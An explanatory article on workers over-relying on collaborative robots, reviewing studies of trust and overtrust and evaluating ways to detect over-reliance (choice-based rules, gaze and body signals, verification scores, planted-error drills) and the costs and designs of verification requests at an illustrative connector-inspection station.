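# Requiring human verification when over-reliance on a robot is detected: how it works and what it costs

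## Why people stop checking reliable robots

In human–robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a task, and often a workspace, while the person keeps some responsibility for the result. Typical cases are factory assembly and inspection, where a robot arm does the repetitive part and a worker does the rest. These robots work well most of the time, but they also fail. In *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) contrast the precise robots in public showcases with robots in practice, whose failures lead to poor outcomes and misunderstandings. The worker is often the last person who can catch such a failure before it affects later work.

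People tend to check a machine less the longer it works well, and then they miss the errors it does make. One remedy is to watch for signs that a worker relies too much on the robot, then require the worker to verify its next action or add a physical safeguard such as slower motion. This also interrupts people who are usually right to leave the robot alone. How much the remedy can help depends on what goes wrong when people stop checking.

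### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Imagine a worker and a robot arm at one inspection station. The arm presses a connector into a housing, photographs the joint, and either passes the unit as sound or rejects it. The worker fits a cable to each unit that passes, and may look at the connector before sending the unit on. (All figures for this station are illustrative.)

The worker's trust is their belief about how well the arm will perform. Researchers often define trust more broadly, as the attitude that another agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose, a definition that *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) takes from John Lee and Katrina See. Reliance is what the worker does, which is to accept the arm's action or result instead of checking it or doing the task themselves. Trust and reliance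 often move together, but the correlation between them is often low, according to a presentation hosted by the National Academies. A worker who doubts the arm may still accept its units unchecked because the line is behind schedule.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a robot matches the robot's reliability. People can trust a robot too much or too little. A worker who trusts a robot arm too little wastes time on pointless checks, so *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than simply try to raise trust.

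Over-reliance means relying on the robot where checking it, or doing the task oneself, would give a better expected result. Suppose the arm misjudges 2 joints in 1,000, while the worker, judging by eye, misjudges 20. If their errors are unrelated, the two will disagree on about 22 units, and the arm will be right on 20 of those. A worker who overrules the arm at every disagreement raises the number of errors from 2 to 20. Leaving the arm alone is then justified reliance, however inattentive it may look. (A check with a gauge, which gives better information than the eye, could still be worth making.)

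Suppose a new batch of connectors has a glossy coating that interferes with the camera, so the arm misjudges 100 joints in 1,000. The worker can now judge the joints more accurately than the arm can, so not checking has become over-reliance, even though nothing about the worker has changed. One missed fault also proves little, because occasional faults get through even when not checking is sensible, and over-reliance may cause no noticeable harm for weeks.

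Counting how often a person agrees with a machine does little to show whether they rely on it too much. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports an experiment with an automated aid that was right 87% of the time. Participants agreed with it on 87% of all trials and on 71% of the trials where it was wrong. The lower rate on those trials means they were exercising some judgement of their own, but they still accepted most of the aid's errors. The overall agreement rate hides this because it matches the aid's accuracy and so looks like excellent calibration.

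### How good experience wears checking down

Most writers on the subject use the term "overtrust", and many apply it both to what people believe about a robot and to their failure to check it. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes an experiment that separates the two by recording both people's beliefs about a robot and whether they checked it.

The study's 110 participants, mostly students or people with an academic background, imagined a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a jungle trip with entertaining videos and a dull car ride to a village, where they could check whether the feeding had worked and call for help if it had not. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three days in a row in the fourth. The cat died if the participant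 took the jungle trip on all three days.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 after the first, second and third weeks. Over the same weeks, control calls fell from 3.2 to 2.6 to 2.3 per person. After the failures, trust fell to 3.4 and calls rose slightly, to 2.6. By then, 64 of the 110 cats (58.2%) had died.

That death rate is higher than the average number of calls would suggest. If everyone had checked at random at the third week's rate, roughly one day in three, only about 30% would have missed all three failures. The checks must therefore have been unevenly spread, probably because some participants kept up a routine while others had nearly stopped. In a workplace, too, the average rate of checking can look tolerable while a few people check almost nothing.

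Ullrich and colleagues also tried to change people's expectations beforehand. Half the participants read enthusiastic customer reviews of the robot and half read disappointed ones. Separately, half saw a video of it preparing food correctly and half saw it fail. The reviews changed initial trust slightly (5.3 against 4.7), but the difference then disappeared until the robot failed. The video had a much larger effect on initial trust (6.5 against 3.5), but one week of good experience narrowed the gap to 7.6 against 6.8. Neither the reviews nor the video had a significant effect on the number of calls or deaths. A warning at the start of a job may therefore change what a worker says about the robot without changing how often the worker checks the joint.

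The experiment by Ullrich and colleagues shows convincingly that good experience with a robot makes people check it less, although the cat was fictional and the robot existed only on video. It is weaker evidence that participants were over-relying on the robot, in the sense of making a choice with a worse expected result. Whether skipping the call after 21 good days was a mistake depends on how likely a failure was and how much the cat was worth, and participants had no way to know how likely a failure was. Ullrich and colleagues partly concede this problem when they consider the objection that anyone would trust a machine with such a record.

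People can also come to trust a physical robot more by using it. In a 2025 experiment with a wearable grasping robot, described in *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, average trust rose from 69% to 86% after participants wore and used the device, and every participant's score increased. Trust fell again when the robot made grasping errors. Trust does not always rise, however. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people making decisions with imperfect automated aids often underestimate how reliable the aids are, and links this to an expectation of flawless performance.

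### Why the habit does not correct itself

A person wearing a grasping robot also holds the object, so they easily notice a bad grasp. But a badly seated connector looks like any other when it leaves the station, and only a check would reveal it. A worker who has stopped checking therefore sees one apparent success after another, however well or badly the arm performs, and each one seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary.

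Workers who check a robot less often take longer to notice that it has become less reliable. Suppose the arm's fault rate has gradually risen to 1 unit in 50 and a check always catches a fault. A worker who checks every unit will find the first fault after about 50 units on average. A worker who checks 1 unit in 20 will need about 1,000, and will miss about 19 other faulty units in that time. In a shift of 400 units, the second worker makes 20 checks and has a two-in-three chance of finding no faults. The worker could then honestly report seeing no problems, though about eight faulty units had left the station.

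A worker who checks 1 unit in 20 will miss an average of 19 faults before catching the first, whatever the robot's fault rate. With a worse robot, the first catch comes sooner, but the average number of faults missed before it is the same. Only more checking lowers that number. If the worker checks nothing, correction has to come from outside, such as from a customer's complaint.

Ullrich and colleagues attribute the psychological side of this to "lack of falsification", meaning that people look for evidence that fits what they already assume and seldom for evidence that could prove them wrong. Immediate reward adds to this, because the jungle trip was pleasant every day and the penalty for skipping a call came late or never. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues write in *Overtrusting robots* that when a system makes errors, its user should normally revise their expectations and adopt some way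 of controlling it. In cases of overtrust, the user either does not perceive the errors or does not make this revision.

Aroyo and colleagues also distinguish overtrust from complacency. Complacency is a lack of vigilance, whereas an overtrusting person assumes that the system can do more than it can. Showing the worker a misjudged joint may help if they believe that the arm never misjudges one, but they will learn nothing new from it if they already know that the arm makes mistakes and have stopped checking because they are bored or in a hurry.

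### Deferring to a robot that is wrong

People also go along with robots they have seen fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot in the emergency, although half had watched it perform poorly as a guide a few minutes earlier.

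Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". In the faulty version, it entered the wrong room and drove in circles before finding the right one. Once the smoke appeared, it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway people had come in through. Further small trials of other failures brought the total to 42 people. In R&D World, Robinette reported that 37 of them followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave the way they had entered.

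The participants may have followed the robot for reasons other than blind faith. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' suggestions that participants may have guessed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment. Most of the participants were college students.

Later results are more mixed. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, ran 112 people through a staged alarm, and 95.28% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) sets out one condition step by step, and in it the robot had first led people to the correct room, so they had no reason to doubt it. Following a competent guide to a real exit may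 be justified. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reviews an online version in which a virtual robot led people all the way out. There, 75% followed a robot with a clean record and 60% followed one that had made a mistake. When a crowd was also running the other way, those shares dropped to 45% and under 12%. So people do respond to evidence against a robot, at least in an online simulation. These studies also tested a single hurried decision in an emergency, which is very different from checking the four hundredth connector of a shift.

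In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants in a simulated drone mission decide 12 times whether to fire a missile. Each time, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall what the mark had been. A robot then gave an opinion chosen at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. They never learned who had been right.

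In the first experiment, with 135 students, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% where the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed in 67.3% of these cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect. Participants' confidence mattered more than either. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

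These participants made their own judgement first and then abandoned it, usually when they felt unsure. The worker at the station could also let a fault through this way, by looking at a joint, suspecting it, and passing it anyway because the arm did. But the task made it easy to feel unsure. Each image appeared for only 650 milliseconds, nobody could look again, and without feedback participants could not discover that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedure. A worker who can pick up the unit and measure it is much better placed to disagree with the arm.

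### A loop of four steps

Ullrich and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that robots generate information about how attentive a person is, and they cite a 2018 call by Wagner and colleagues for research on mental models and for more transparent robots. They also suggest a cruder alternative, building in harmless failures at regular intervals. People would probably keep watching a coffee machine that overfilled every third cup, for example. Ullrich and colleagues concede that such failures would annoy users and harm the maker's reputation.

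Aroyo and colleagues drew up their 2021 research agenda after a workshop with about 25 participants. They call for a shared definition of overtrust, research on deception and on people's habit of treating robots as human, a clearer division of responsibility among those involved, an analysis of liability rules, and better public education. The agenda does not cover how a station might detect over-reliance during the work and respond to it.

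This kind of intervention runs as a loop. The system first observes the worker, for instance where they look or how quickly they accept each unit, and then assesses whether this amounts to over-reliance. To do that, it also needs to estimate how likely the arm is to be wrong on the current unit, because a brief glance that is reasonable with the old connectors is careless with the glossy ones. The system has to work with probabilities because if it could identify bad joints with certainty, it could reject those units without involving the worker.

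The trigger is the rule that turns such a judgement into an intervention. The mildest intervention is a calibration cue, which prompts the worker to reconsider their reliance without stopping the work. A stronger one is a verification request, which holds the unit until the worker has checked it. A physical safeguard changes the arm's motion, for example by slowing or stopping it, and protects the worker without needing any judgement from them. It doesn't help the worker catch a badly seated connector unless the slower pace gives them time to notice it.

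The last step is release, when the system returns to normal working once the reason for the intervention has passed. If this happens too early, the worker may start over-relying on the robot again within the hour. If it never happens, the station has a permanent inspection step, which makes the detection pointless.

Each round of required verification reduces output. At six seconds a check, verifying all 400 units takes 40 minutes out of a shift, and verifying one in ten takes four. Verification also tires workers, which can undo its benefit. Most of the units they check will be fine, so they see more evidence that checking is unnecessary, and a tired worker can learn to press "confirm" as automatically as they once let the units pass. No published experiment appears to have run the complete loop of detecting over-reliance and requiring verification on a physical robot while measuring both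 lost output and fatigue. The evidence comes from separate studies in settings as different as driving simulators and circuit-board inspection. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) points out that much of the research on trust in robots has relied on scripted behaviour, simulations or hidden human operators.

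## How over-reliance is detected

Sensors can often record whether a worker is relying on the robot, but a camera pointed at the worker does not show whether the reliance is excessive, which depends on how well the robot and the worker each do the task.

Much of the research measures trust rather than reliance, although the correlation between them is often low. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a machine to save time or effort, or to find out what it can do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and describes how researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance. A sensor may therefore predict a worker's answers to a trust questionnaire very accurately but be little help in deciding which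 units to hold back.

### Watching what people choose

A person's choice between using a machine and doing the task themselves is direct evidence of reliance. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a detector based on such choices and tested it online with a drone simulator. Participants flew a drone along a road and stopped at checkpoints, where they either let the drone inspect the road for potholes automatically or judged the image themselves. The analysis covers the 116 people who completed at least 15 checkpoints.

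The detector uses four probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the machine does the task correctly, and P_trust is the person's estimate of that chance. P_man is the chance that the person does the task correctly by hand, and P̂_man (with a hat) is the person's own estimate of it, in other words their self-confidence. Okamura and Yamada define over-trust as the case where both of these hold:

P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

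Over-trust means that a person believes the machine is better at the task when in fact the person is better. Under-trust means that the person believes they are better when in fact the machine is. Okamura and Yamada infer these beliefs from the person's choice instead of measuring them, since someone who picks the automatic inspection presumably expects it to do better than they would. The detector therefore identifies choices to rely on the weaker party, which is close to over-reliance as defined here.

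At every checkpoint, the algorithm sets a flag to 1 if the person chose the automatic inspection while P_man was greater than P_auto, and to 0 otherwise. The program declares over-trust and shows a calibration cue if the current flag and at least one of the previous two are 1, so a single lapse does not trigger the cue.

Because the rule uses only the current checkpoint and the previous two, it also misses some patterns of reliance. Someone who relies on the machine at every third checkpoint and does the others by hand will never trigger it, however long the bad conditions last. Someone who picks the machine at random half the time will trigger it at 37.5% of checkpoints (0.5 for the current choice, times 0.75 for at least one of the previous two), and someone who picks it at random one time in five will trigger it at about 7%. The rule is therefore much better at detecting settled habits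 than occasional reliance, which is reasonable if a single mistake does little harm but risky if it could be serious.

The algorithm also needs advance information about whether the person or the machine is better under the current conditions. The researchers could supply this in the simulator because they set the drone's reliability, at 90% in good weather and 50% in a storm, and designed the images so that people would succeed more than 75% of the time. People who inspected by hand were right 81% of the time in good weather and 86% in bad, so on average the drone was better in good weather and people were better in bad, as assumed. However, those averages cover only the checkpoints that people chose to inspect themselves, and the program applied the same comparison to everyone. A participant who could spot potholes 95% of the time would have done better than the drone even in good weather,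 but the program would have classified their reliance on it as appropriate.

For real workplaces, Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating the machine's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and estimating the person's from the task and the conditions or from trial runs. At the connector station, the factory could have workers judge several hundred joints of known condition, some with the old coating and some with the glossy one. The factory would also need to detect when the glossy batch arrived. If the system kept using the arm's earlier error rate of 2 joints in 1,000, it would raise no alert throughout the batch, even if the worker never looked at a joint.

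A better expected result also depends on more than accuracy. In the simulator, the researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may use automation to save time or lighten their workload, and propose multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, which is below 1 for someone who would rather get on with another task. This makes the model a better description of why people choose the machine, but to judge whether they should, a designer would have to put a value on the lost time and on the errors.

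Many robots have no button for choosing between automatic and manual work, so the system must infer the choice from something else, such as whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the choice into a physical task. Their 54 participants took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks, and before each of the robot's steps they could let it continue or take control. A log of those decisions would supply the behavioural half of a detector, but it would be harder to interpret because taking control forfeited the reward for that step. A participant who let the arm continue may have doubted it but wanted the money.

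Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, criticise the drone rule for counting wrong choices without considering what the person has experienced. Someone who has just watched the machine fail on one kind of task will probably be more careful with similar tasks than with different ones. Their alternative uses a neural network to estimate, before the person chooses, the probability that they will hand the current task to the machine, based on the history of tasks, cues and choices. The network makes one estimate assuming the person sees a cue and another assuming they do not. The program compares both estimates with the machine's probability of success and shows the cue if this would narrow the gap by enough.

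The researchers trained the network on data from 151 online workers, who each did 60 tasks in which they read distorted characters themselves or left them to an AI. It predicted the workers' choices with 81.6% accuracy. In a second experiment with 52 people, decisions stayed about as good when the program withheld more cues. Decisions had become worse in the earlier group, where cues were dropped at random. This is encouraging evidence that prediction can reduce interruptions, though the two groups were not in the same randomised trial.

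The target is questionable, however. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 50%, the person should hand over every task, but the program would count handing over 70% of them as a perfect match. Its measure of reliance also leaves out the person's own ability, which the drone rule includes. A factory using the predictive approach would do better to keep the network and replace the target with a comparison between the worker and the robot.

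### Reading movement and gaze

People at a workbench show how they are dealing with a robot by watching it or looking away, and by stepping back or moving in time with it. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate trust from such signs while a physical robot arm poured chemicals.

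Each of the 14 participants, who were students and research staff, held a beaker while the arm brought a second one and poured its contents in. The researchers said that the chemicals were hazardous, but used coarse salt. Between cycles, a program varied how long the arm took (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body and how high it poured. After each new trajectory, the participant said whether it promoted trust better than their favourite so far. Motion sensors on the body and data from the arm supplied seven indicators:

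| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attention to the robot's hand | How directly the person's head points at the gripper, from 0 to 1 |
| Attention to the task | How directly the head points at the area where the pouring happens, from 0 to 1 |
| Displacement | How far the head has moved from its starting position |
| Speed synchronisation | How closely the speeds of the person's hand and the gripper match, after scaling each to its own range |
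| Reaction time | The delay between the robot's first movement and the person's, as a share of the robot's movement time |
| Predictability | How smoothly the robot moves, calculated from sudden changes in its acceleration |
| Legibility | How gently the robot's path curves, which may make its goal easier to guess |

The two attention scores estimate gaze from the direction of the head, tilted by ten degrees, so they miss glances made without turning the head. The scores also overlapped so much that the researchers dropped the one for attention to the robot's hand. For each remaining indicator, they calculated how the average changed between the favourite trajectory and the new one. They then combined three machine-learning models' predictions of which trajectory the participant would prefer.

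The combined model was right 84.07% of the time. Its AUC was 0.90, which means that, given one case of each answer, it would rank them in the right order about 90% of the time (guessing would give 50%). These figures rest on little data. Fourteen people made 15 comparisons each, giving 210 samples, and the researchers added 630 synthetic ones. They generated each indicator separately from a bell curve fitted to the real data, then labelled each synthetic sample by a majority vote of its five nearest real neighbours. The paper describes this step before the split into training and test data. If the test data included synthetic samples, the figures partly reflect how well the model reproduced the labelling rule. Synthetic samples also don't belong to any particular person, so the figures are a poor guide to how the model would perform with a new worker.

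A more basic limit is that the model predicts which of two trajectories a person preferred. The labels do not record whether the robot was likely to err or whether the person should have checked it. Someone may prefer a fast, direct movement and still inspect every result. So the 84% is not a detection rate for over-reliance, and a factory would need to collect a different kind of label before it could use the model to decide when to require a check.

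Individual differences make the signals even harder to use. Campagna and colleagues found that reaction time and attention to the task contributed most to the predictions. Across the whole group, a marked drop in attention to the task usually went with a preference for the new trajectory, which fits the idea that people look less closely when they trust a robot. Participant 14 followed this pattern, but participant 6 showed the reverse, with greater attention going with a preference for the new trajectory. A rule that treated looking away as a sign of trust would therefore have misjudged participant 6.

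Other results were also unexpected. People who moved around more tended to trust the new trajectory more, while those who froze tended to trust it less. Smoother robot movements did not reliably increase trust, perhaps because people found them slow. Campagna and colleagues conclude that trust models need to be personal. A detector of over-reliance would then need examples of both justified and excessive reliance from each worker, and someone would first have to tell the two apart by another method.

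### Physiological signals

Skin sensors can pick up changes that a camera cannot. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, recorded heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity from 30 people as they took turns stacking blocks with a robot arm. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every block. The researchers then trained a model to predict which of three trust levels the answers fell into. The model was 77.3% accurate using skin conductance alone and 77.1% using heart activity alone. Combining all the body signals raised accuracy to 78.5%, and adding a measure of the stack's stability raised it to 81.1%. The stability measure alone, which needs only cameras, gave 73.1%.

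The experiment does not clearly show that the body signals track trust. Participants saw the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with the picture inverted, in increasing order of difficulty. Trust and mental workload were both highest in the hardest condition and lowest in the easiest. Heart activity and skin conductance respond to effort and stress, so the model may partly have been detecting how hard people were working. Separating trust from effort would be harder on a factory floor, where lifting a box also raises a worker's pulse. Such sensors also raise legal questions about monitoring workers, so there is little at present to justify wearing them for this purpose.

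### Comparing checks with a norm

Another approach is to measure how thoroughly a person checks the robot's work instead of assessing their state of mind. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that complacency is generally defined as monitoring an automated system less often than some norm requires, with failures as a result. Setting that norm is hard because a worker who checks less than last week, or less than a colleague, may simply have become more efficient.

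Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, based their standard for adequate checking on the task itself. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could verify the diagnosis by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after 10 seconds, so every look left a record. For each fault, the researchers had worked out which readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis. The verification score was the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering the repair, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

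The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. About three-quarters of the 23 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, these students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error. The size of the difference is uncertain because only about six people caught the error. But the result is more useful for a trigger than anything from the trust sensors, because the percentage of readings opened separated the two groups before the wrong diagnosis, while there was still time to intervene.

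A person may also check one function of a machine thoroughly and neglect another. The aid in the experiment both raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and Bahner and colleagues separately measured how often students looked at the system when no alarm was on. They found no link between this and how students checked the diagnoses. At the connector station, a worker might re-examine every unit that the arm rejects and never look at one that it passes. An overall count of inspections would hide this, so the system would need separate norms for rejected and passed units.

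Whether someone is judged over-reliant can depend on which checks the norm requires. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a newer version of the same simulation and distinguished between readings that were relevant to a diagnosis and the smaller set that was necessary to confirm it. Over three blocks of work with a reliable aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. A detector that required every relevant reading would have judged them increasingly complacent, when they had learned which readings they could skip.

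Even with the right norm, a system that counts how often people look at the readings misses some over-reliance. Of the 18 participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in that experiment, 11 had opened every necessary reading but did not act on what the readings showed. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, found the same in 5 of 11 cases. The system would have rated all 16 of these people as fully attentive.

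The scores can also be too close together to give a clear threshold. In the 2010 experiment, participants who saw the aid fail at the start of a two-hour session went on to open 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for those who did not see it fail. That difference is statistically reliable for a group, but for one worker in one session it could come down to a single skipped reading.

To use the method at a physical station, a factory would need an eye tracker, or a gauge that records when the worker uses it, because a joint lies in plain view and the system could not otherwise tell whether the worker had checked it. The factory would also have to decide what a complete check consists of, such as looking at the latch on both sides of the connector, and how often one is worthwhile. Participants in the simulation were told to verify every diagnosis, so any omission counted against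 them, but a worker beside a reliable arm may be right to skip most checks. The verification score measures how far a worker falls short of a full check, so it measures over-reliance only when a full check was worth making.

### Planting errors

All of these methods observe a worker while the robot is probably right. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues instead propose making the machine wrong on purpose and checking whether the person notices. They call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. Anyone who accepts the planted mistake is flagged as potentially over-reliant.

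The proposal has five steps. The organisation decides what kind of mistake would make the machine worse than a person working alone, assesses the risks, runs the drill, checks that the drill has done no harm, and then helps people who failed, starting with a simple warning. In a hypothetical example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the email system could block it. Hunter and colleagues report no trial of the method, but they outline one with about 150 medical students to test whether a drill reduces over-reliance or merely makes people too suspicious of good advice.

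A drill has an advantage over other detectors because the investigator knows the correct answer. It can therefore identify workers who inspect units but don't notice the faults, which a count of inspections can't do. But failing a drill is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems. Suppose the arm is so reliable that the best policy is to check one unit in 20. A worker who follows that policy perfectly will miss, on average, 19 out of 20 planted faults. The drill measures the share of faults this worker would miss, but whether that share is too high depends on how often the arm produces real faults.

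Drills are also slow. At one planted fault per 1,000 units, a worker who handles 400 units a shift will encounter one every two and a half shifts, so 20 drills would take 50 shifts. If the worker caught ten of the 20, their true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Planting ten faults per shift would give the same information in two shifts, but the worker would then encounter about 12 planted faults for every genuine one. Anyone who noticed would start checking more, so the test would no longer measure their normal behaviour. The extra checking may be welcome because it keeps people alert, much like the harmless failures that Ullrich and colleagues suggested. For detecting over-reliance, drills are better suited to reviewing a station every few months than to deciding whether to hold the next unit.

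The danger of a drill depends on which error is planted. Hunter and colleagues say that investigators need to be confident they can end a drill before it causes serious harm, and should be less confident of this where people work under time pressure, decisions are irreversible or there are few fail-safes. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment. A robot arm moving close to a person can meet all three of the risk conditions. If it strikes someone's hand, for example, the movement can't be undone. A factory should therefore never plant an error in the arm's motion, grip or safety stops while a person is within reach.

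Planting an error in a finished result is safer. The factory could put a badly seated connector into the line, record its serial number and have a scanner further along block it. Someone would still have to make sure that the scanner worked, or the drill would send a faulty product to a customer. Hunter and colleagues also warn that constant testing may make staff anxious and lead some to switch to AI tools that do not run drills. A worker at a fixed station cannot switch robots, but may well resent being tricked.

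### How many alerts are correct

Whatever signal it uses, a detector that runs all day will produce many false alarms if over-reliance is uncommon. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of over-reliant moments that it flags, and specificity is the share of other moments that it correctly leaves alone. Assume that both are 84% and that the worker is over-reliant at 10% of moments. (The pouring study's 84% is a different quantity, but it gives an idea of the accuracy that researchers report for related tasks.)

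Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are over-reliant and the detector flags 84 of them. Of the other 900, it wrongly flags 16%, or 144. That makes 228 alerts, of which 84 are correct, or about 37%. Nearly two alerts in three would interrupt someone who was relying on the robot appropriately. The result depends heavily on how common over-reliance is:

| Share of moments that are over-reliant | Correct alerts per 1,000 moments | False alerts per 1,000 moments | Share of alerts that are correct |
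|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 157 | 10% |
| 10% | 84 | 144 | 37% |
| 30% | 252 | 112 | 69% |

Checks would seem less worthwhile to the worker than the 37% suggests, because an over-reliant moment usually does not involve a fault. In a shift of 400 units, the same detector would raise about 91 alerts. If each alert led to a check, and the arm misjudged one joint in ten at over-reliant moments and 2 in 1,000 at the others, the worker would find three or four misjudged joints in 91 checks. More than 95% of the requests would look pointless to the worker, including most of those that the detector got right.

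Requiring the detector to flag two moments in a row before it raises an alert would reduce false alarms. The drone rule uses repetition in a similar way. If the detector's errors were independent, about 75% of its alerts would be correct, although it would miss 29% of over-reliant moments instead of 16%. In practice the errors would not be independent. A worker whose normal manner looks like inattention, as participant 6's might, would set off the same false alarm repeatedly, and a second reading would add almost no information.

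Using the detector only when the robot is likely to be worse than the worker is a better way to increase the share of alerts that are correct. If over-reliance rises to 30% of moments during the glossy batch, 69% of the alerts in that period will be correct with the same sensors. If the detector still ran all day, raising both sensitivity and specificity to 90% would make only 50% of alerts correct. A factory with a limited budget should therefore spend it on finding out when the arm becomes unreliable before spending on closer monitoring of the worker.

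## What a verification request asks of the worker

When a detector raises an alert, the station still has to get the worker to examine the joint. A message on a screen takes almost no time, but the worker can easily ignore it. Having the worker press in the connector by hand guarantees their involvement but takes much longer. The table lists five designs for the connector station, from least to most demanding.

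| Design | What the worker sees | What the arm does meanwhile | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration cue | A short message, such as "The camera often misjudges this batch" | Carries on as normal | The message disappears and the unit moves on |
| One-click confirmation | The question "Is this joint sound?" and a "Confirm" button | Stops, leaving the unit in the fixture | The unit stays where it is, or passes when the time runs out |
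| Check against named evidence | An instruction to measure particular points on the joint | Stops while the worker measures | The unit goes to a tray for unchecked units |
| Own judgement first | The joint without the arm's verdict, and a choice between "Seated" and "Not seated" | Stops, and its verdict stays off the screen | The unit goes to the tray for unchecked units |
| Doing the step by hand | A notice that the worker should seat the next connectors | Parks out of reach | No connectors go in until the worker starts or a supervisor returns the task to the arm |

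### Cues that leave the work running

Okamura and Yamada tested four calibration cues in their drone simulator, where people inspected the road by hand or left it to the drone. They recruited 194 people and assigned them at random to five groups. One group got no cues. When the program detected over-trust, each of the others got one of the following:

- a red warning triangle
- a tone falling from 400 to 250 hertz
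- a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea"
- a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state

Each cue appeared just after the participant pressed the "Auto" button, and visual cues stayed on screen for two seconds. The cues didn't stop the automatic inspection, so they could only influence later choices.

Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. According to the instructions, people inspecting by hand were right 75% of the time on average, and the drone was very reliable but could be affected by the weather. After three practice checkpoints, participants inspected six in good weather, when the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. Throughout, an indicator in the corner of the screen showed all five groups the drone's current reliability. Participants never learned whether an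 inspection had been correct.

The analysis compares each person's first six checkpoints with their tenth to fifteenth, when the storm had set in and cues could appear. In the table, d′ measures how well the inspection results separated roads with potholes from roads without. A score of 0 means no better than guessing.

| Group | People analysed | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, bad weather | d′, bad weather | Correct results, bad weather |
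|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

People who got no cue barely changed their behaviour, and the rise from 15% to 22% was not statistically significant. They could hear the thunder and see the reliability indicator drop, yet they left most inspections to a drone that was now right only half the time. Every group had the indicator, so the experiment cannot rule out some effect from it, but it was clearly not enough. A factory that puts a permanent reliability figure above the arm should not expect workers to start checking when the figure falls.

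All four groups with cues inspected by hand significantly more often during the storm than before it. The written message had the largest effect. People who saw it inspected by hand significantly more often than those who got no cue or saw the cartoon drone, and their d′ was significantly higher than that of the group without cues.

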